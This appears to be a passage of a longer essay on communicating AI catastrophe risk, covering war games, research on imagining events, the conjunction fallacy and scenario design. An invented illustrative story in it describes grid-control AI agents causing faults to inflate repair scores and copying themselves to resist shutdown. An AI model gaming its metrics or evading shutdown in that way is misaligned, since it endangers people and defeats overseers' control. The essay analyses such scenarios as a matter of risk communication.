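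On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played through a simulated crisis over Taiwan. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that members of both parties played the US government while an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The session was closed to the public. One of its subjects was what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that congressional staff also played.

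Most of these stories are about people misusing AI. The adversaries were criminals in the European sessions and a foreign state in the congressional one. RAND's rogue-agent exercise is the exception, so readers can't infer much about how many officials have considered the risk of losing control of AI from a list of governments that have "war-gamed AI".

### What playing adds to reading

A player in the exercise has to vote on whether to keep using a dangerous AI, with incomplete information and a rival two months behind. Someone who only reads that a committee voted 6–4 to keep using it can decide that the committee was foolish and move on.

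Players also have to respond to other people's decisions. In one AI Futures game, the United States proposed a treaty to pause AI, and China sought support for a counterproposal. Even trading partners such as Brazil refused, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In another game, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because a month's output from its chip factories was now a larger share of what remained. A lone author could have thought of either event, but would have had no other players to prompt the idea.

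RAND's players found that their plans conflicted. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and in the first turn they didn't know which they were facing. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems that the group's plan relied on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should smash machines that might be infected.

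Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding, because nobody had settled beforehand how bad a wave of AI-enabled attacks must be to count as a national crisis. A written scenario can skip this delay by having the government declare an emergency in the first paragraph.

### What organisers have measured

Nearly all the published findings are organisers' records of what happened in the sessions. At RAND, notetakers write down the discussion, and analysts who watched it go through the notes for recurring questions and requests. Fifty people played the four sessions on rogue agents. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 people about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The three European sessions had 45 to 60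 players in total.

Such records are decent evidence of what informed people ask for when given a particular crisis. The virus players, for example, gave top priority to better systems for detecting outbreaks early. But the records do not show whether anyone left with a different view of how likely the crisis was, or did anything differently at work a month later.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. Facilitators have seen far more games than any player, but they also designed or chose the game, and they remember the sessions that made a point well. CSER says the team gives players questionnaires before and after playing and that papers will follow, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

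There also seems to be no published comparison with people who didn't play. The obvious test would be to recruit a hundred willing officials, pick half at random to play, and give the others the same scenario to read. Without it, nobody can say how much of the effect comes from playing and how much from spending an afternoon thinking about AI. One person who had tried both an AI Futures game of more than six hours and a different game of an hour and a half guessed that they had learned about the same amount from each.

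Individual testimony can be striking, as the title of Adler's essay suggests, but the essay doesn't show what a sceptic would take away from the exercise. Adler had worked on AI safety for years and already agreed with the organisers that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

### How exercises mislead

Whoever writes the briefing can hardly avoid building in assumptions, so it helps to check whether a finding just repeats the briefing. Players in all four of RAND's rogue-agent sessions wanted better ways to identify an attacker, but the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. Many also said that an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this was because the agents had spread so far in the scenario. The clash between confronting China and cooperating with it is more informative, because the players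 had to work that out for themselves.

Changing an assumption can change the ending. In one variant of the AI Futures game, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another variant, where China was the more competent and worried government and the Americans behaved as expected. A player who took part in both attributed this to China's weaker bargaining position. That is plausible, but each variant was played only once, so the dice or the players might explain the difference just as well.

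Superhuman ability is especially hard to act out. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, which suggests that games make AI look too weak. Games can also make AI look too strong. In the game that the AIs won, they gained much of their power by advising and persuading people, and the player who described it wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A human player can't be superhumanly persuasive, so the other players have to agree to be persuaded. A write-up in which the AI "convinced" a government should include the argument it used, so that readers can judge whether it would have worked.

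Players may also act out a plot they already know. The recommended reading for the Montréal session is *AI 2027*, in which the AI plots against its makers and a whistleblower exposes it. A player who has just read it may introduce a whistleblower because the story has one. Two signs of this are characters who act on things they couldn't know yet, and players who explain a move by what happens in the story instead of what their character wants. Earlier exercises shaped *AI 2027*, so when later players who have read it produce similar events, they do not independently confirm it. RAND asks for no preparation, which removes the set reading, but players may still draw on films they remember, such as *The Terminator*. An AI opponent trained on past Chinese operations could similarly repeat the past too closely.

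Exercises reach few people. With a dozen players per session, it would take about 45 sessions to include all 535 members of Congress. Those who attend tend to be interested already. RAND, for example, invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It helps to check the list of players before reading an exercise's conclusions. Of the 50 people in RAND's rogue-agent sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and one session had only one official among its 12 players. The other 33 people were analysts, so the findings are mostly about what policy analysts would do if they were in charge.

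A run of similar endings is not a forecast, because the share of games that end in disaster depends on the odds the organiser sets. Suppose the dice make the AI disloyal in two-thirds of games, and the players lose three-quarters of those games and win all the others. Half of all games then end in disaster ($\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$). If the organiser changes the dice so that the AI is disloyal in one game in six, the share falls to an eighth, although neither the players' skill nor the real world has changed. Playing thousands of games would measure the share more precisely, but it still wouldn't be the probability of anything outside the game. Readers should be suspicious of any report that "most games ended in catastrophe" if it omits the organiser's odds.

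Repeating a game is more useful if the organiser changes one thing between runs. Smith and colleagues suggest doing this by giving some future players a quick way to identify the attacker. If those players still can't agree on a response, slow identification was not the main problem.

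## Making an unseen harm easy to imagine

Most people who encounter an imagined AI disaster will read or watch it, since a tabletop exercise has room for only about a dozen people. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. The early experiments mostly found that it does. Later ones are much less consistent, and few of them concern AI.

The usual explanation for the effect is *availability*. Most people can't calculate the chance of an earthquake or an election upset, so they judge it partly by how easily they can remember or picture one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit in 1973. It often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when an event comes easily to mind for another reason, such as a good film about it.

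### An election, an arrest and a cable subscription

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The effect was inconsistent in another experiment, in which 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

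Carroll also had some students explain how the imagined result came about, and they were no more convinced it would happen than students who only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people invent causes for it. Forecast scenarios such as *AI 2027* consist largely of explanation. If Carroll's finding holds for them, imagining the ending alone might change a reader's estimate as much as reading all the steps leading up to it.

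*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of work from 1985) describes what Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. The cable study is unusual in measuring what people did as well as what they said. But the homeowners may have subscribed simply because imagining cable reminded them that they would enjoy it, which has little to do with judging how likely something is.

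### When the harm is hard to picture

Sherman and his co-authors then tested what happens when people struggle to imagine something. They told students about a made-up disease. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students only read the symptoms, and others tried to imagine having them. Compared with only reading the symptoms, imagining them made the disease seem more likely when they were familiar and less likely when they were obscure.

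The students apparently took their difficulty as a sign that the disease was improbable. Difficulty recalling things has a similar effect. People who try to recall many risky things they have done find it harder than people who try to recall a few, and they conclude that they are at lower risk, even though they have listed more reasons to worry.

"Loss of control to a misaligned superintelligence" is hard to picture, much more like an inflamed liver than a headache. If the disease result carries over, asking readers to imagine human extinction by unspecified means could leave them less worried than merely mentioning it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an AI risk, so this is a guess.

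*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the warnings that connects to their own lives. The paper comes from campaign and policy groups that want the public to mobilise, and it recommends talking about concrete harms instead. This may well raise concern, but making readers worry about deepfakes does not by itself make them worry about extinction or teach them anything about it. A writer whose subject is extinction has to make extinction itself concrete, which is much harder.

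### Attempts to find the effect again

Psychologists who repeated the disease experiment found the same pattern for an invented disease but not for AIDS. Women felt more vulnerable to AIDS after reading the symptoms, while men felt more vulnerable after imagining them.

Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. Thirty students imagined 90 future encounters with people they knew, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. A day later they imagined half of the encounters several more times and then rated how plausible each one was, from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating for unpleasant encounters from 2.27 to 2.77 and for pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81. Ratings for neutral encounters barely changed. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated scenes easier to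 imagine, more detailed and more emotionally arousing. The link with arousal was at least as strong as the link with ease, so availability may be only part of the explanation.

Other work also suggests that emotion plays a role. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* reports that, compared with people who did arithmetic problems, those who imagined the bad consequences of risky activities felt worse and then judged the activities riskier. In *Risks, real and imagined*, Bulley and Schacter (2021) describe a study in which older adults imagined catching COVID-19 in a scene fitted to their own lives. Afterwards they saw a greater risk and looked for more information about it.

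Imagining a harm vividly does not always make people rate its risk higher. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, asked some of their 277 participants, many of them students, to imagine sitting in a restaurant on holiday and hearing explosions and gunfire. A second group thought about terrorism in general terms, and a third did neither. The restaurant scene scored 5.56 for vividness on a seven-point scale, against 4.49 for the general thoughts. Yet people who imagined it rated the risk of terrorism at 2.67 out of 7, about the same as the third group's 2.64. The group that thought in general terms gave the highest rating, 3.05, though these differences in risk ratings could have been due to chance.

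Bø and Wolff suggested that news coverage had already made terrorism so easy to picture that imagining one more scene had no effect. They next tested climate change, which they expected people to find more abstract. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020), 170 students either imagined scenes such as a flooded basement or thought generally about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent. Again, imagining the scenes made no difference to perceived risk.

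The climate experiment is a weak test, however. The imagined scenes were only slightly more vivid than the general thoughts. The students found both hazards equally easy to imagine, so the planned comparison between an easy hazard and a hard one wasn't possible. The main question was how risky it would be "if you experience" more floods, so the answers show how bad students thought floods would be but reveal little about how likely they thought floods were. Both studies were also too small to detect a slight effect reliably.

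Vonken, Candel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility*, randomly assigned 237 medical students in the Netherlands to read a story about antibiotic resistance, write one, or read plain information. The story provided for reading described a student who prescribed the wrong kind of antibiotic and then saw how badly a resistant infection could hurt a patient. Neither reading nor writing a story did more than the plain information to convince the students that they or their patients were at risk.

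Most of the successes involve things people had little other basis for judging, such as an invented disease, an arrest or a close election. The clearest failures involve hazards they had already heard a lot about. AI catastrophe falls between the two, since many people have seen it in films but few have carefully estimated how likely it is. This pattern comes from looking back over a handful of dissimilar studies, so it is only a reason to test a story on readers before relying on it.

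### One victim or many

People tend to give more to help a single identified person than to help many people described by statistics. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*, and researchers have traced it in several experiments to the distress that a lone victim provokes. Sympathy may start to fade as soon as there is a second victim. This is a problem for anyone describing a catastrophe that could kill billions, because its scale, which is the reason to care about it, also makes it hard to feel.

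Tabi Ward tested the effect with AI risks for an honours thesis. According to the research team's online summary, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story. Topics included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in numbers. Readers reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

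Concern rose after every story, but since everyone read one, some of that rise may come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between versions is more reliable. The statistical versions left readers 0.06 points less concerned on the study's scale than the versions with a single victim. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in so large a sample ($p = 0.016$), but the gap is too small to notice in a conversation.

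The team attributes the gap to vividness, meaning how concrete and striking readers found the story. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. One figure caption in the summary describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this is almost certainly a mistake. In the reported analysis, the effect through vividness favours the single-victim stories, so if vividness raises concern, those stories must have been the more vivid ones. But the researchers didn't vary vividness separately from the number of victims, so another difference between the two versions could be responsible.

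The story that readers found most compelling was about one person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. A story about something that hasn't happened can evidently be as compelling as real cases, but one story isn't enough to tell whether the future setting helped or whether readers simply find nerve agents frightening.

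The team contrasts two ways of describing a dangerous AI. In one, a thought experiment, someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. In the other, AIs earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. The team expects the second to worry people more because it is easier to picture, but Ward's experiment didn't compare the two.

### Letting people write themselves in

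*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes the reader the main character of a story, whereas a published story has the same victim for every reader. Participants answer questions about their lives. A language model then writes the opening of a story about an event as it might happen to them, predicts how the event would affect them and sketches a plot. Participants continue the story, and whenever they pause, the software suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

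The researchers tested it on science funding with 1,007 people and on protecting satellites from cyberattack with 894, but not on AI risk. In the first experiment, people spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training. In the second, they wrote about a day when an attack on satellites disrupted everyday services. Each experiment also randomly assigned people to two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the subject, and the other used the same software to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

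Everyone then answered questions about policy and about *psychological closeness*, meaning how near the risk felt to their own lives. The table shows how much higher the personal-story group scored, in standard deviations. A gap of 0.36 means the average person in that group scored higher than about 64% of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Against reading an expert's story | Against writing about something unrelated |
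|---|---|---|
| Closeness: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness: satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Policy attitudes: satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but people's policy views changed much more for satellites than for science. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue over the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, the personal story had almost no effect on the policy views of people who already knew the subject well.

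That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. For science, the researchers asked only about the personal benefits of past research and the health research agency's share of the federal budget. For satellites, they asked seven questions, including whether people would vote against a candidate who cut the funding. The comparison stories differed too. In the science experiment, the comparison story was a hopeful account of a girl whose cancer was cured, while the personal stories were about going without care. Some of the personal stories' advantage over that account may come from describing a loss.

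The closeness result is also less impressive than it looks. One of the questions asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, just after they had spent six minutes imagining it. People answered all the questions immediately after writing, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The main measures didn't include how likely people thought the event was. Closeness also doesn't depend on the event being possible, since the researchers show how to set up the software for a world in which gravity stops working. They warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal.

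Participants' comments are probably more useful to a writer than the averages. Many had never realised how much of their day relied on satellites, especially for paying by card or phone. A catastrophe story can likewise make readers aware of dependencies they rarely notice. But the precise detail of a 14-month wait divided people. It was the second most common reason they gave both for the story working and for it failing. Some didn't believe the number, and others accepted it but didn't believe that funding cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

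Some people became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. One wrote that they had been thinking more about science funding in their own life than about science funding overall. Others said the satellite story never explained how the attack caused the disruption or what could have prevented it.

Writers often aim for immersion, the feeling of being lost in a story, which researchers call *narrative transportation*. In these experiments, policy attitudes were more strongly associated with how close the issue felt than with immersion. The personal stories were also no more immersive than the expert ones once the researchers accounted for closeness. The researchers measured all of these at the same time, so they can't say which caused which. Still, a plainer story set in the reader's world may influence attitudes more than a gripping one that feels distant.

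### Video, pictures and length

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports an experiment on foreign policy that compared an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and the kind of short summary survey researchers normally use. The researchers expected the video to stir the strongest emotions and change policy preferences the most. It did no better than the plain long text and slightly worse than the illustrated one. All three long versions beat the short summary on every measure except how attentive people were.

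Results for an AI-generated clip in a survey may not hold for a cinema release, and studies of released films have to account for audiences who chose to watch. The long versions could also include more content than the summary, so length alone may not explain their advantage. Even so, a writer with a small budget would do better to expand a paragraph into a few good pages, perhaps with pictures, before paying for video.

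### One warning, rewritten

Here is a warning of the usual abstract kind:

> Misaligned AI agents in critical infrastructure could resist correction, causing catastrophic loss of life.

And here is an invented story that makes roughly the same claim:

> Ruth Pell's father sleeps with an oxygen machine plugged in beside his bed. At ten past two on a January night, it stops. She moves him to the spare cylinder, which lasts six hours, and tries to call an ambulance, but her phone has no signal. AI agents have run the local electricity network for a year. The company scores them on how fast they repair faults, and they have scored very well because they learned to cause small faults that they could repair at once. An engineer noticed on Monday, and tonight she tried to switch them off. They had already copied themselves to a contractor's computers, and they kept sending commands that conflicted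 with the engineer's, so the substations tripped one by one. Eleven other companies use the same agents, and no law required any of the twelve to test the off switch. When the others hear the news, they try to switch their agents off too, and by breakfast the power is out in all twelve regions.

| In the warning | In the story | What the change is for |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss of life" | One man and his oxygen machine | Gives the reader a single victim who is easy to picture. Ward's result suggests that this helps only slightly. |
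| "Critical infrastructure" | A plug, a phone with no signal | Reveals something the reader also depends on, as the satellite stories did. |
| "Misaligned" | Agents that cause faults to improve their scores | Replaces a term that is hard to imagine with behaviour that is easy to follow. |
| "Resist correction" | Copies that keep sending commands | Shows the mechanism, so the reader doesn't have to supply a machine that hates people. |
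| "Catastrophic" | Twelve regions without power by breakfast | Connects Ruth's night to the scale of the warning. |
| No mention of policy | Nobody had to test the off switch | Keeps the personal story from hiding the decision behind it. |

The story never describes Ruth as frightened. Early users of the As-If Machine objected to being told what they felt, so its designers removed those statements, and participants supplied the fear themselves. People may mind less being told what someone else feels, but most readers can work out how Ruth feels.

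The rewrite is less probable than the warning it illustrates, because all of these details would have to come true together. It also gives readers more to reject. The line about twelve regions is the most likely to be rejected, since a power engineer might know of a manual override that would keep most of the substations running. The writer should ask a power engineer before publishing, and change the number to two if the engineer believes only two regions would fail.

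## Choosing between one detailed path and several

The details that help a reader believe Ruth Pell's story also make it less likely to come true. Whenever two events $A$ and $B$ both happen, $A$ happens, so $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

### The invasion of Poland

Professional forecasters also commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would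 suspend relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although adding an invasion cannot make the outcome more probable.

The table shows this result and two others. The averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
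| Break in US–Soviet relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil example had a smaller effect because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway. They also asked students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by likelihood. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. In their experience, adding a cause makes an outcome seem more likely mainly when the cause explains the outcome well, is fairly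 likely itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

A skilled scenario writer looks for exactly such causes, so a well-made story can mislead readers more than a clumsy one.

### Did the forecasters learn something?

Nick Tarleton objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007), which discusses the Istanbul test, that each forecaster saw only one version of the question. If an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break in relations, and nobody in the first group thought of it, then the second group was right to give a higher number because its question mentioned the invasion. The first group's mistake would be failing to think of the invasion, which is different from the conjunction fallacy.

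Another commenter, Hastings, gave a mathematical version. A person who is asked whether an enormous number has a factor beginning with 2 can only guess. If they are also told the factor, they can check it by simple division and become certain.

This is the best defence of the detailed scenario. A reader who cannot see how software could kill anyone may learn from Ruth's story that it could do so by cutting off electricity, and may reasonably become more worried. But nobody can check a step in a story about 2030 by division. A third commenter also pointed out that at least one of the Istanbul groups was wrong in any case, because either the first group's estimate was too low or the second group's was too high. Neither event happened in 1983, which is consistent with both estimates.

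The objection doesn't explain the experiments in which the same person saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Although the students could see both options, 58% chose the second. For another group, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, and the error rate fell to 29%. The plausible link between age and heart attacks apparently caused many of the mistakes.

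A detail can inform readers, but it can also persuade them merely because it fits the story. Asking each reader how likely the story is, and how likely the same outcome is by any route, can reveal this error. A reader who gives the story 10% and the outcome 5% has made a mistake, because the chance of the outcome includes the chance of the story. A reader who raises both estimates after reading may have learned something.

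### What ten steps cost

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given those before it, the whole story has a probability of

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

Each step sounds likely, but the whole story would be false about nine times in ten. For the story to have an even chance of coming true, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

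A critic can abuse this calculation by dividing any event into many small steps and giving each one 80%, which makes almost anything look improbable. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps, and once the first five have happened, the sixth may be nearly certain. At 95% per step, the same ten-step story has a probability of about 60%. Many details also aren't steps the outcome depends on. Ruth's father could have been on a dialysis machine without changing what happened to the electricity network.

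The 11% is also the chance of one route to the ending, and there may be others.

### Why the likeliest story can be too early

A *modal path* is the single course of events that a forecaster considers most likely. A *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. AI 2027 illustrates why an event's date on the modal path can be years away from its median date.

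After *AI 2027* appeared, a writer called Yitzi published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI takeoff into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen, and that such shocks were partly why their median was later than their modal path. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have an independent 30% chance, a writer choosing the likeliest course of events will leave out all three, even though at least one of them is more likely than not to happen.

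With exactly three shocks, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$. The possible futures look like this:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No shock | 34.3% |
| Only a market crash | 14.7% |
| Only a war over Taiwan | 14.7% |
| Only public unrest | 14.7% |
| Two of the three (three combinations at 6.3% each) | 18.9% |
| All three, as in Yitzi's story | 2.7% |

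Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2027 unless there is a shock, and any shock delays this until at least 2030. The 2027 story is then more than twice as likely as any other in the table, but the event has only a 34% chance of happening before 2030, so the median date is 2030 or later. A forecaster can therefore honestly publish the 2027 story as the most likely one while betting against it.

The shocks aren't independent, however. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market. The chance of at least one shock could be anywhere from 30%, if the three always came together, to 90%, if they never overlapped. A shock also has to be large enough to matter. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that the computing power used for the largest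 AI was growing about fourfold each year, so the tariffs would cause a delay of a few months at most. They thought a full recession might matter more.

### Why the general risk can exceed the risk in any story

Multiplying steps shows that a particular catastrophe story is unlikely, and sceptics sometimes stop there. An advocate can answer that the world needs only one of the stories to come true. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is

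$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

Even if a sceptic is right that each story is improbable, they could still be wrong to dismiss the risk, because catastrophe could come about in several ways. Sceptics can make the same kind of argument for safety, which can also come about in several ways.

The routes may not be independent. Suppose all five require AI to speed up its own development dramatically, which has a 25% chance, and each route then has a 20% chance of happening. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 17%, because there is a 75% chance that the speed-up never happens and all five fail together. Counting the same catastrophe twice under different names also inflates the total. If the 5% estimates were made up, combining them in a formula doesn't make them better supported.

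Engineers combine both kinds of calculation in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures where any one is enough. A fault tree can show which scenarios share a cause, but it doesn't supply their probabilities. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) took a similar approach, analysing AI catastrophe as sets of pathways on the grounds that other technological risks can be analysed this way too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that scenarios had become more sophisticated but that there were still few methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance.

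Stories are much better suited to describing one sequence of events than several alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to rate an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely routes, such as a careful plan failing. Readers of a single vivid scenario may therefore overestimate how likely that scenario is and underestimate how likely the broader danger is. Describing more routes might not help much, because, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected, an explanation sounds more like guesswork the more often it contains "or", even though each "or" makes it more likely to be true.

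### Grey goo

The risk from nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines at the scale of molecules, became tied to one image. K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "nanotechnology" to a wide audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler (2004) recalls in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he feared the prospect of cancer cures and clean energy would make readers ignore the dangers, so he sketched a worst case. In this scenario, which became known as "grey goo", tiny machines that could feed on almost anything and copy themselves might escape, spread like pollen and turn all life on Earth to dust within days.

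In Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted Drexler's description and warned that a simple laboratory accident could lead to such an ending. Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and felt calm about the future afterward. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He was the kind of reader Drexler had worried about. In 2002, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller in which a swarm of self-replicating machines attacks people.

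The image then became associated with people who hadn't used it. When the Prince of Wales, now King Charles, raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. A leading article in Times Higher Education that May suggested he had paid more attention to *Prey* than to the scientific literature. He replied in July 2004, in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and didn't believe in the scenario. He had other concerns, none of which depended on self-replicating robots. He worried that only an estimated 5 per cent of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went on environmental, social and ethical questions, and he asked whether companies might patent nature and who would be liable if something went wrong.

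By then Drexler had begun arguing against his own scenario. In a paper of June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to take on the difficult engineering of a runaway replicator. University of Toronto Magazine reports another of their arguments, that natural materials are too chemically varied for one machine to feed on them all. Drexler still held that runaway replication was physically possible, and that people might deliberately build terrible weapons with nanotechnology. The *Sydney Morning Herald* nevertheless reported that he now saw "nothing to fear from nanotechnology", and mentioned the weapons two sentences later.

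Drexler said he would still have described the risks but given them a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have given readers a different picture sooner, of a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

It is less clear how much damage the image did. In August 2004, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* blamed it for much of the public's doubt about the field, but surveys give little support for this. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed 20 pieces of research for a network of science museums. Fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and those surveyed were mostly positive about it. In one American survey, 8% of respondents had read or discussed *Prey*, but this didn't significantly predict how respondents weighed nanotechnology's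 risks against its benefits. In another, 16% agreed that nanotechnology might lead to tiny self-replicating robots spreading uncontrollably.

Drexler's main complaint was that researchers in loosely related fields were so keen to separate themselves from grey goo that they falsely denied the ideas behind it. Surveys of the public can't show whether he was right, and he wasn't neutral, since the researchers were rejecting his own ideas. But the Prince's experience fits his account, because the image of grey goo gave critics an easy way to dismiss him when he was asking about safety budgets.

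### Several scenarios

The obvious remedy is to write several stories. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI research automates itself and accelerates, and in whether one actor dominates, according to the web edition, *The future of AI*. Each scenario lists its assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, AI runs out of good data, investors lose interest, and the story ends with either cheap, useful tools or a wave of automated hacking.

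To choose the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations picked nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the United States, China and others sign a binding limit on dangerous models. These questions have $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped similar ones among those that remained.

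A set like this makes it hard to mistake one path for the whole claim, and a policymaker can check whether a proposal works in several futures. But readers can learn little from it about which future is likely. The team left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the set manageable, not because it thought those futures unlikely. So seven bad endings out of ten would not mean a 70% chance of a bad future. The team also left a global economic crisis and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply out of its final nine questions, because it treated them as influences on those nine. Comparing the scenarios therefore won't show how often shocks delay AI.

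Ten endings also take a long time to read, and people may read only the one that matches what they already think. Each ending still has the same weaknesses as any other detailed story. In the hacking ending of "Plateau", a huge training run succeeds, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's assumption that AI has hit a hard ceiling. The more endings a set has, the less impressive it is when one of them comes true.

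*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any new government policy so that officials can add one and see what changes. This makes the scenarios useful for testing policies but less useful as a forecast, because real governments would react.

### Branches and general claims

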